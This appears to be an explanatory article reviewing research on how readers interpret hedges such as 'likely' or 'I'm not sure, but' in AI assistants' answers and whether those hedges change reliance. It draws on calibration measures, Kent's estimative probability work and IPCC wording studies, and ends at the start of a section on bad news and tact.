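# How people read hedged language from AI assistants, and whether it changes how much they rely on it

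## What counts as a hedge and how reliance is measured

An AI assistant's wrong answers usually read much like its right ones. The assistant can signal doubt with a hedge, which is a word or phrase that weakens a statement's certainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Psychologists have studied for decades how listeners interpret hedges from other people, and researchers now run similar experiments with hedges from AI systems. They study what readers take the hedge to mean and whether readers then follow the answer, reject it or check it.

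A hedge may keep someone from accepting a wrong answer, but it may also lead them to doubt a right one. Most of the field's vocabulary is meant to distinguish these two effects.

### One answer in five forms

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869, and the assistant could respond in at least five ways.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
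| Verbal probability | The Suez Canal very likely opened in 1869. |
| First-person hedge | I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
| Percentage | There is an 80% chance that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
| Answer withheld | I don't know when the Suez Canal opened. |

A plain statement has no marker of certainty, but readers seem to treat it as confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed people the openings of answers, which used phrases common among 2023 models. Participants chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened with phrases like "I'm certain".

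A verbal probability, such as "likely", expresses a degree of likelihood in words. The number a reader assigns to the phrase is that reader's numerical reading, and these readings vary a good deal from person to person. A percentage states the number directly. A first-person hedge describes the speaker's state of mind and may not give a likelihood at all. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges with the impersonal "It's unclear, but it seems like" in an experiment on medical questions. Abstention, or withholding the answer, differs from hedging because it leaves the reader nothing to accept or reject.

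In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) ordered nine ways of expressing uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution, through ranges and qualifying words, to a bare "we may be wrong", no mention of uncertainty, and outright denial that any exists. They also separated direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. An assistant that adds "if my sources are correct" is expressing indirect uncertainty.

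If OpenAI's models follow its rules, ChatGPT users should mostly see hedges expressed in words rather than numbers. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for conversational hedges ("I think", "It might be") and tells models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging improves the outcome only when the answer is wrong.

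Researchers who want to isolate the effect of wording keep the content fixed and change only the phrase. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a prompt that requests 50 sentences conveying one answer, ten at each of five levels, from high confidence down to declining to reply, though it is unclear how a refusal can convey the answer. Unprompted hedges also differ from elicited confidence, which someone has asked the model to give.

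### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the system's answer, usually whether they adopt it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and argued that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them, without judging its advice case by case.

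Kim and colleagues used both kinds of measure in their experiment. Participants who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers agreed with the AI system 74.8% of the time, against 80.9% for participants who saw none. The two groups rated the system's trustworthiness almost equally, at 3.86 and 3.90 on a five-point scale, but the group that saw hedges was less willing to say they would use it, at 2.91 against 3.25. If the researchers had used only the belief scale, they would have missed this difference.

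People's reports of their own behaviour can mislead too. Participants in the same experiment opened at least one linked source for roughly 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the condition, but said they had drawn on their own reading of the sources for 64% to 72% of answers. Some may have counted reading a link's title, since one participant explained that the title alone had been enough confirmation.

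People can rely on an AI assistant too much, by accepting wrong answers (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting right ones (underreliance). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance strictly as behaviour and links the two terms to "misuse" and "disuse", which Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997 in research on automation. To see both errors, researchers need separate acceptance rates (the share of answers that people adopt) for right and wrong answers.

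Pooling the cases where a chatbot is right with those where it is wrong can hide a real effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. When all the answers were analysed together, these two effects cancelled out and trust seemed not to matter.

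### Calibration and discrimination

How well a hedge can work also depends on the model, because a hedge is informative only if it tends to appear on wrong answers.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right at that confidence. If a model attaches 70% to each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them should be right. A common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE, for which Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. The analyst sorts N answers into M bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

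$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right, and conf_m their average stated confidence. An invented case with 100 answers and three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
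| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. On average, stated confidence differs from accuracy by six percentage points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the table scores about 0.65.

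A model can have either property without the other. If it assigns 70% confidence to all of those 100 answers, 70 of which are right, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which answers to doubt. If it assigns 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is 0.43, which is very poor. The badly calibrated model would be far more useful for deciding where to put a hedge.

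Words like "probably" fit neither measure until someone converts them into numbers or at least ranks them. When hedges are recorded only as present or absent, it is easier to measure targeting, the extent to which hedges appear on wrong answers and not on right ones. One part of targeting is hedge precision, the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Precision alone can make a model look better than it is, because a model that hedges only one answer scores 100% if that answer is wrong, even though it leaves all its other errors unhedged.

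### A hundred answers

In another invented case, an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a reader accepts or rejects each one. The reader makes a correct call by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Where the hedges are | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 63 | 24 | 80% | 10% | 69 |
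| On every answer | 49 | 15 | 50% | 30% | 64 |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 60 | 9 | 30% | 14% | 81 |

Hedging every answer cuts overreliance from 80% to 50%, but it also lowers the reader's correct decisions from 69 to 64, because the reader rejects 14 more right answers and only nine more wrong ones. This is a worse result if both kinds of error matter equally, though it could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

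When hedges appear mostly on wrong answers, the reader's correct calls rise to 81. The reader accepts 69 answers in total, only slightly more than the 64 accepted under blanket hedging, so a study that reported only overall acceptance would find the two policies nearly alike. A fall in acceptance is therefore not an improvement by itself. Judging whether a hedge has helped requires separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers.

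The example generously assumes that the reader takes a selective hedge more seriously than one that comes with every answer, since the reader accepts nine errors rather than 15. That seems plausible, but the argument doesn't need it. If the reader discounted hedged errors only as much as under blanket hedging, and every hedge fell on an error, the reader would still make 78 correct calls.

A similar contrast has appeared with real people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a condition in which the experimenters placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI system was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns went from 79% to 74%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In another condition, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of hedged errors fell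 less, from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. The samples are small (the experimenters' hedges covered 36 wrong turns), and the differences for the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact figures.

### The usual experiment

Most experiments in this area use psychology's judge-advisor design. A participant sees a question and an AI answer, then gives their own final answer. The researchers randomly vary the wording of the AI answer, so any difference in behaviour must come from the wording or chance.

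Kim and colleagues ran a typical experiment with 404 participants and eight yes-or-no medical questions. They took the AI answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose them so that half were right. In the hedging conditions, they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge on a randomly chosen half of the questions and left the rest of each answer unchanged.

Agreement in such a design is only indirect evidence of reliance, because a participant might have reached the same answer alone. In this experiment, people who never saw the AI answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, so the 80.9% agreement among people who saw unhedged answers is evidence of reliance only to the extent that it exceeds that baseline.

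Other researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, then let them revise it. Raees and Papangelis found this method in 20 of their 22 studies. It lets researchers identify the informative cases, where someone who started out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer or someone who started out right keeps their answer despite bad advice. The method is somewhat less realistic, since few people write down a guess before consulting an assistant. Kim and colleagues skipped the initial answer because they did not expect participants to know the answers unaided.

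Zhou and colleagues used a variant in which people either relied on the AI's answer or said they would look it up later. In the scored rounds, relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up earned nothing.

All these designs give clean comparisons but leave out much of ordinary use. Placing hedges at random makes them uninformative, so an experiment like the medical one measures the effect of a phrase but gives little evidence about an assistant whose hedges track its errors. The effect of hedging also depends on the share of wrong answers. The invented reader from above accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones without hedges, and 70% and 50% with a hedge on everything. If correct decisions mean accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, blanket hedging leads this reader to make five fewer when 70 of 100 answers are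 right, but five more when only 50 are right, as in many experiments. Results from an AI system that is wrong half the time may therefore make hedging look more helpful than it would be for users of a more accurate assistant.

The stakes in these studies are usually low. Participants in the medical experiment were not asking about their own symptoms, and participants in Yazan and colleagues' study could earn ten pence a question for accuracy. Raees and Papangelis note that people seem to scrutinise AI advice more when a mistake would have consequences for them, as with an email to their boss. Lay participants or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies in their review, and seven studies simulated the AI system.

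Few experiments follow people over repeated use, though early experience may affect later responses. Zhou and colleagues gave participants 50 rounds with feedback. When five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds were phrased confidently, scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the confidence of the wording matched accuracy again.

Many studies also prevent participants from looking things up, or reduce searching to clicking a button. Yazan and colleagues let people search freely and tracked the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

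## What numbers people attach to words such as "likely"

How much a hedge affects a reader's behavior depends partly on how much doubt the reader thinks it expresses. Psychologists have measured this mostly with phrases used by doctors, forecasters and climate scientists, not by AI systems. A well-known early case comes from American intelligence work.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies estimated that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what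 odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. He began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the estimates it had approved over the previous months.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned numerical odds to each of 11 phrases, but soon decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. In their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used only five bands. They left "possible" out of the table and reserved it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, which rules out the phrase "serious possibility".

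In the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a percentage, in steps of ten, or marked that no number applied. The policy officers answered a simplified version of the questionnaire.

| Phrase | Kent's figure | Kent's range | Analysts' most common answer (Wark) | Analysts within 10 points of it |
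|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% | 90% | 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% | 75% | 90% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% | not asked | |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% | 20% | 85% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% | not asked | |

Wark treated a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed, including "likely", for which the most common answer was 70%, and "unlikely", for which it was 20%. "Possibly", "might" and "could" failed, and so did "serious possibility", on which only 49% of analysts agreed. The test is lenient, since readings of 60% and 80% for "likely" both count as agreeing on 70%. Policy officers, who read the estimates, mostly gave lower figures than the analysts who wrote them. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with 90% for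 the analysts.

Kent also distinguished judgements about existing facts from judgements about matters that may still be undecided. An analyst who sees only military planes on a runway may say that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which someone on the ground could check. But even the country's leaders may not know whether they will lengthen that runway. When an AI assistant says that the Suez Canal very likely opened in 1869, its hedge resembles the one about the airfield. Much of the research since Kent has used risks of illness or projections of climate change, so the numbers people attached to words in those studies may not apply exactly to hedges about facts.

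Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted the table. They argued that artificial definitions give language a false precision, and they wanted to keep loose expressions such as "may well". Kent disliked this view but agreed with them that many readers will take only a general impression from a word, however carefully the writer has chosen it. In a later introduction to Kent's article, the CIA wrote that his efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail.

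### Ways of collecting readings

Most studies show people a phrase and ask for a single percentage. This is quick, but it hides the range of percentages a person thinks the phrase covers, and answers of 50% are especially hard to interpret. When a respondent marked several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded the average. Someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as 50%, the same as someone who thought it meant an even chance.

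Asking for a range avoids this problem. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read sentences about climate change. For each sentence, participants used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the writers meant, and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

A membership function records still more. The researcher takes one word and finds out how well it describes each of many probabilities, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For one invented reader, the function for "likely" might look like this:

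| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

A reader asked to put one number on "likely" might say 70%. A function that rates how well each probability fits the word can also show that, for this reader, 80% fits almost as well and 50% is a stretch. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues tested this approach in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986) and found that people's functions predicted other judgements they had made separately about the words.

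People tend to agree more on how to rank the phrases than on what numbers to attach to them. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 phrases in a fairly similar order, although the percentages they gave differed considerably between the countries.

How researchers ask people about these phrases sometimes makes little difference to the results. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz got highly consistent results from three methods: asking for the best single number for each phrase, asking for the range of numbers that suited it, and giving people numbers from 5% to 95% and asking which phrases were appropriate.

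The answer options can greatly change the number people attach to a word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on how lay people interpret words for medical risks. In one study it covers, women who had been treated for breast cancer could choose only from options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% picked 1 in 10,000 for "rare". In other studies, which did not restrict answers this way, "rare" averaged 10%, a thousand times as high. People seem to have placed the word near the bottom of whatever scale they saw.

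Researchers usually ask people what probability a word expresses, but they can instead ask which outcome it brings to mind. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) contrasts the two approaches. As its title suggests, people tend to associate "possible" with outcomes at the top of a range. For example, if a student's test scores usually fall between 50 and 80, it sounds natural to say she could possibly score 80, even if she does so only once in twenty tests. Someone who puts "possible" at around 40% when asked for a number may therefore use it in conversation for much less likely outcomes.

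### Average readings and their spread

Three reviews pool the numbers people have attached to such phrases, drawing on different but overlapping sets of studies. Andreadis and colleagues found 24 studies that asked lay adults to put numbers on health-related phrases in English. The studies covered 145 terms, but only 14 had enough data to pool. Vogel and colleagues calculated averages for 35 phrases from 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, about half of which presented the phrases in a neutral context. An earlier review, *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), compared the averages for 52 expressions across 20 studies of students, medical workers, science writers and others.

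The table's averages come from these reviews. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, provides the spread of individual readings for "possible". The spread for "likely" comes from Reagan and colleagues. A dash marks a figure missing from the pooled results.

| Phrase | Average reading | Lowest and highest study averages | Lowest and highest individual readings | Source of the average |
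|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 7% | – | – | Vogel and colleagues |
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% | Andreadis and colleagues |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% | Same |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | 17–89% | Same |
| Perhaps | 50% | – | – | Vogel and colleagues |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% | Andreadis and colleagues |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% | Same |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | 50–95% | Same |
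| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% | Same |
| Certain | 95% | – | – | Mosteller and Youtz |

The reviewers drew different conclusions from these figures. Mosteller and Youtz thought averages varied little enough that most expressions were worth standardising. Vogel and colleagues described a common consensus across studies, although the studies differed by more than chance on 29 of the 35 phrases. Andreadis and colleagues called the readings extremely variable. A separate review, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, found five terms that lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably.

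Much of this disagreement disappears when averages are separated from individual readings. The average for "probable" ranges only from 66% to 74% across studies, while individual readings range from 20% to 100%. The average is stable because individual differences cancel out over many people. A writer can therefore predict fairly well how thousands of readers will interpret "probable" on average, but not how any one reader will. The extremes in the table come from a few unusual respondents, so they exaggerate the disagreement between two typical readers. The individual ranges for the health terms also come from only four studies.

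"Possible" is harder to pin to a number because people seem to use it in more than one sense. Mosteller and Youtz found stable averages for other words but singled out "possible" as an exception, because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had already noticed two of these meanings. Statisticians often use "possible" for any probability above zero, whereas in ordinary speech it tends to mean a fairly low chance, less than "probable". Ulmer and colleagues' range of 17% to 89% covers both how people interpret the word and how they use it themselves, so it does not measure misreading alone. An average of 43% may match few people's understanding of the word.

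Even words that sound absolute get average values short of 0% or 100%. "Certain" averages 95%. "Impossible" averages 7% in the work of Vogel and colleagues and 1% in that of Mosteller and Youtz. These averages need some caution because nobody can answer below 0% or above 100%. One careless answer of 90% for "impossible" raises the average, and no answer below 0% can offset it.

Mosteller and Youtz also proposed a rule for modifiers: adding "very" halves the distance between a phrase's average and the end of the scale. "Likely" averages 72% in the health studies, 28 points short of certainty, so the rule predicts 86% for "very likely", close to the observed 84%. The rule works less well for "very common", where it predicts about 79% but the pooled average is 60%, hardly more than for "common" alone. The averages for "common" and "very common" come from different studies, which may explain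 part of the mismatch.

People don't place seemingly opposite phrases at equal distances from 50%. In 1967, Lichtenstein and Newman asked 188 men to put numbers on phrases that included opposites such as "quite likely" and "quite unlikely". Reagan and colleagues later found that positive phrases usually lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. The health averages show the same pattern, with "likely" 22 points above 50% and "unlikely" 32 points below it. By those averages, "unlikely to be wrong" means an 82% chance of being right, while "likely to be right" means 72%.

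Ulmer and colleagues note that some researchers who study language models convert the models' hedges into percentages, using average human ratings from studies such as Lichtenstein and Newman's or Beyth-Marom's 1982 article on translating probability words into numbers. A calibration figure calculated this way reflects how an average reader interprets the hedges, and the person using the assistant may interpret them quite differently.

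### First-person phrases

Almost all of these figures are for impersonal phrases. AI assistants often hedge in the first person, and OpenAI's rules ask for expressions such as "I think", but there is little evidence on what percentage people attach to "I think" or "I'm fairly sure". None of the 35 phrases that Vogel and colleagues pooled is in the first person, nor are any of the terms that Andreadis and colleagues pooled. Vogel and colleagues' list includes "reasonably certain", which resembles "I'm fairly sure", but it hasn't been established that people read the two alike.

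The closest data are Wark's, from 1964. Analysts most often read "believe" as 70%, the same as "likely", but only 55% of them gave a figure within 10 points of that, against 83% for "likely". They most often read "feel" as 50%, and only 35% gave a figure within 10 points of that. The answers clustered around three different figures, and at least a fifth of respondents said that no number suited the word. Analysts agreed more when the verb appeared in a full sentence. For one sentence saying "we believe" something will not be the case, 76% gave a figure within 10 points of 80%.

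Wark's figures come from people who worked in or near intelligence agencies, where "we believe" was a standard institutional phrase that Kent listed as a synonym for "probable". A member of the public who reads "I believe" in a chatbot's answer has no such convention to draw on, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how that reader will interpret it.

Kent raised a further difficulty that applies directly to assistants, which often combine hedges, as in "I think it's likely". If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, a literal reader might multiply them:

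$$0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$$

Together, "we believe" and "likely" would then leave the claim only slightly more probable than not. Kent thought writers almost never intended this. In his view, they added "we believe" out of modesty, and "likely" alone should indicate the odds. He had no data on whether readers saw it that way.

### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person

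Readings of a word such as "likely" may vary widely because people hold settled but different views of what it means, or because each person gives a different answer every time. If three hypothetical readers put a number on "likely" twice, a month apart, each would give about the same number both times in the first case and different numbers in the second.

| Reader | Settled views | Shifting views |
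|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60%, then 60% | 60%, then 90% |
| Ben | 75%, then 75% | 75%, then 75% |
| Chloe | 90%, then 90% | 90%, then 60% |

Each column contains the same six numbers, which average 75%. In the column of settled views, all of the spread comes from differences between people. In the other column, each person averages 75%, and all of the spread comes from variation in each person's own answers. Surveying these readers only once would give identical results in both cases.

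Studies that question the same people repeatedly suggest that the numbers attached to words such as "likely" vary mostly between people. Wallsten and colleagues found large but stable differences between individuals. Vogel and colleagues cite several other studies that reached the same conclusion, including one in which Dhami and Wallsten argued that each person has a stable vocabulary of probability words, which may differ considerably from other people's.

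This affects how to interpret the overlapping ranges in the health review. Some people put "rare" as high as 80% and some put "common" as low as 10%, and Andreadis and colleagues concluded that patients might not regard a "common" side effect as more likely than a "rare" one. The figures don't establish that, because they may come from different people, and someone who gives "rare" a high number may give "common" a higher one. The overlap does mean that one patient's number for "rare" can exceed another's for "common", which is a problem for a doctor who gives both patients the same leaflet.

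Stable differences between readers are also easier to deal with than random variation. A regular user could learn what an assistant means by "likely", as people learn which friends exaggerate. Experience would help much less if the same user read the word differently each day.

People keep to the usual order less often when the words appear in real sentences. In the climate experiment by Budescu and colleagues, most participants put at least some phrases in the wrong order, such as by giving a sentence with "likely" a higher probability than one with "very likely". Participants without definitions to consult averaged 1.8 such reversals each. Some reversals may be inconsistency, and some may reflect what participants already thought about sea levels or heat waves.

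### Readings pulled towards the middle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, published numerical definitions for its probability words, roughly as Kent had wanted. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" a chance below 10%. Budescu and colleagues took 13 sentences based on that report and tested whether people understood the words as the panel intended. The table covers the 65 participants who saw no definitions and compares the range each gave for a phrase with the panel's range.

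| Phrase | Panel's definition | Reader's range entirely inside | Partly inside | Entirely outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| Likely | above 66% | 8% | 74% | 18% |
| More likely than not | above 50% | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9% | 72% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 5% | 45% | 51% |

Falling entirely inside the panel's range is a strict test, because a reader who thinks "very likely" covers 85% to 97% has understood the panel quite well but counts only as partly inside. The last column, which is more informative, shows that about half of the participants set even their lowest plausible value for "very unlikely" above 10%, and about a third set their highest plausible value for "very likely" below 90%.

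Psychologists call such readings regressive, meaning that people read words for high probabilities as lower, and words for low probabilities as higher, than the writer intended. Budescu and his co-workers have since found the same pattern in larger groups, including a nationally representative American sample in 2012, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the result to 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Mother Jones reports that the public read "very unlikely" as 41% on average.

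Part of the explanation is that the panel's definitions are more extreme than ordinary usage. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that people also gave less extreme numbers when asked what the words meant in daily life, without a climate sentence. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used those everyday readings from Americans to set new boundaries between the phrases, then checked the boundaries against how Australian and British participants had read the climate sentences. About 40% of readings agreed with the new scale, compared with 26% for the panel's own. Most readings still fell outside the new definitions, as one would expect when individuals differ so much.

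Ordinary usage can hardly explain an average of 41%, though. If "unlikely" averages 18%, the rule from Mosteller and Youtz would put "very unlikely" at about 9%, which is within the panel's definition. Some of the gap may arise because errors at the ends of the scale can only push an average towards the middle. If nine out of ten readers take "very unlikely" as 5% and the other reads it backwards as 95%, the group averages 14%. But a few confused readers can't explain why half the participants in the 2009 experiment set their lowest value above 10%.

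Negative wording appears to make people's judgements worse. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) found this effect when it reanalysed the 2009 data. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", such as the statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. The original analysis found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so these double negatives may not explain the effect.

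People also don't always read probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant. It depends on how the writer has defined the words. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels define "common" as a risk of 1% to 10%, but Andreadis and colleagues found that lay people read it as about 59%. Their reading went past 50% because in everyday English a common event is one that happens often. The guidelines define "rare" as a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the average reading of 10% was at least a hundred times too high. Similarly, if an assistant said "very likely" only when it was at least 97% sure, most users would probably take it to be less sure than it was.

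Readers can still misinterpret these words when definitions are available. In the 2009 experiment, another 67 participants could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. They did somewhat better overall, but 52% still gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the panel's. Printing the numbers next to the word works better than providing a separate table.

The panel amended its guidelines partly because of the 2009 experiment, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. After the 2014 study, however, N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft one of the panel's summaries, saw no need for change. He argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and that none had seriously objected, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. The lack of objections is weak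 evidence of understanding, because someone who takes "very likely" to mean 75% sees nothing in the sentence that reveals the mistake and so has no reason to object. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication": people assume that everyone else reads the words as they do.

### One sentence, two decisions

Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points may sound academic, but they can reverse a decision. Suppose that an assistant tells two neighbours that their pipes are unlikely to freeze tonight. Each could take a precaution that costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100. If p is the chance of freezing, and the neighbours care only about average cost, the precaution is worthwhile when

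$$100p > 20, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.2$$

Two neighbours can reason correctly from the same sentence and still act differently. One takes "unlikely" to mean 10%, expects a loss of 10, and does nothing because the precaution costs more than that. The other takes it to mean 30%, expects a loss of 30, and pays for the precaution.

At least one of them has still made the worse choice. If the true chance is 10%, the neighbour who pays spends 20 to avoid an average loss of 10. If it is 30%, the neighbour who does nothing saves 20 but loses 30 on average.

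The neighbours' different readings matter only because the break-even point lies between their two figures. Both would take the precaution if it cost 5, and neither would if it cost 50. A vague word is therefore harmless in many decisions but misleading when the odds are close to the break-even point.

With a break-even point of 20%, "unlikely" is a particularly unhelpful word. The study averages in the health review run from 13% to 27%, so some groups of readers would on average take the precaution and others would not. The climate panel's definition would not help a reader decide, because it covers anything below 33%. A reader who had learned Kent's table, where the word covers roughly 20% to 40%, would take the precaution. The average reader in the health studies, at 18%, would narrowly decide against it.

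## Why the same phrase is read differently in different settings

The neighbours with the freezing pipes attached different numbers to "unlikely". The same person also attaches different numbers to a phrase, depending on what it describes and who says it.

### Common and rare events

Weather forecasters make a good test case because the US National Weather Service defines the phrases they use in forecasts of rain or snow. "Slight chance" means 10% or 20%, "chance" means 30% to 50%, and "likely" means 60% or 70%. In the first of two experiments for *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox asked professional forecasters to interpret such phrases in medical situations. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average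 when it concerned whether a footballer's twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken, but 18% when it concerned life-threatening effects of a flu jab. In a forecast of rain or snow, 18% would be a "slight chance".

An event's base rate is how often it happens in general. Sprains are common, while severe reactions to flu jabs are very rare, but the two also differ in how serious they are, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of base rate. In the second experiment, students judged matched forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate, as rated by a separate group. Wallsten and his co-authors again found that people gave higher numbers for more common events. When the forecast was for snow in the North Carolina mountains, students gave "probable" a higher number in December than in October. The effect was strong for "possible" and phrases that express higher probabilities,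 and much weaker for low-probability phrases such as "rarely".

The students' answers looked roughly like an average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate. Suppose a reader normally takes "likely" to mean 70% and weights that meaning and the base rate equally. That reader would take "likely" to mean 75% for something that happens 80% of the time, and 40% for something that happens 10% of the time.

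Whether this adjustment is a mistake depends on the speaker. A forecaster who calls snow likely has presumably already allowed for the month, so a reader who also adjusts for it counts it twice. But if the speaker loosely means "likelier than you'd think", the adjustment brings the reader closer to what they meant. When an assistant answers a factual question, the equivalent of a base rate would be how plausible the answer seems to the reader. Someone who finds the answer surprising may well read "likely" as weaker than someone who half expected it would, though these experiments didn't test that.

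Context can also change how people interpret exact numbers. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), describe an experiment in which Windschitl and Weber told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was Honolulu tended to choose "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group later remembered a higher percentage.

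Researchers have found that the probabilities people assign to most vague expressions vary more within a given context than with no context. Wallsten and Budescu think this is probably because people interpret the context differently. For example, a reader who considers October snow routine and one who has never heard of it will average the meaning of the same word with different base rates for snow.

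### Bad news and tact

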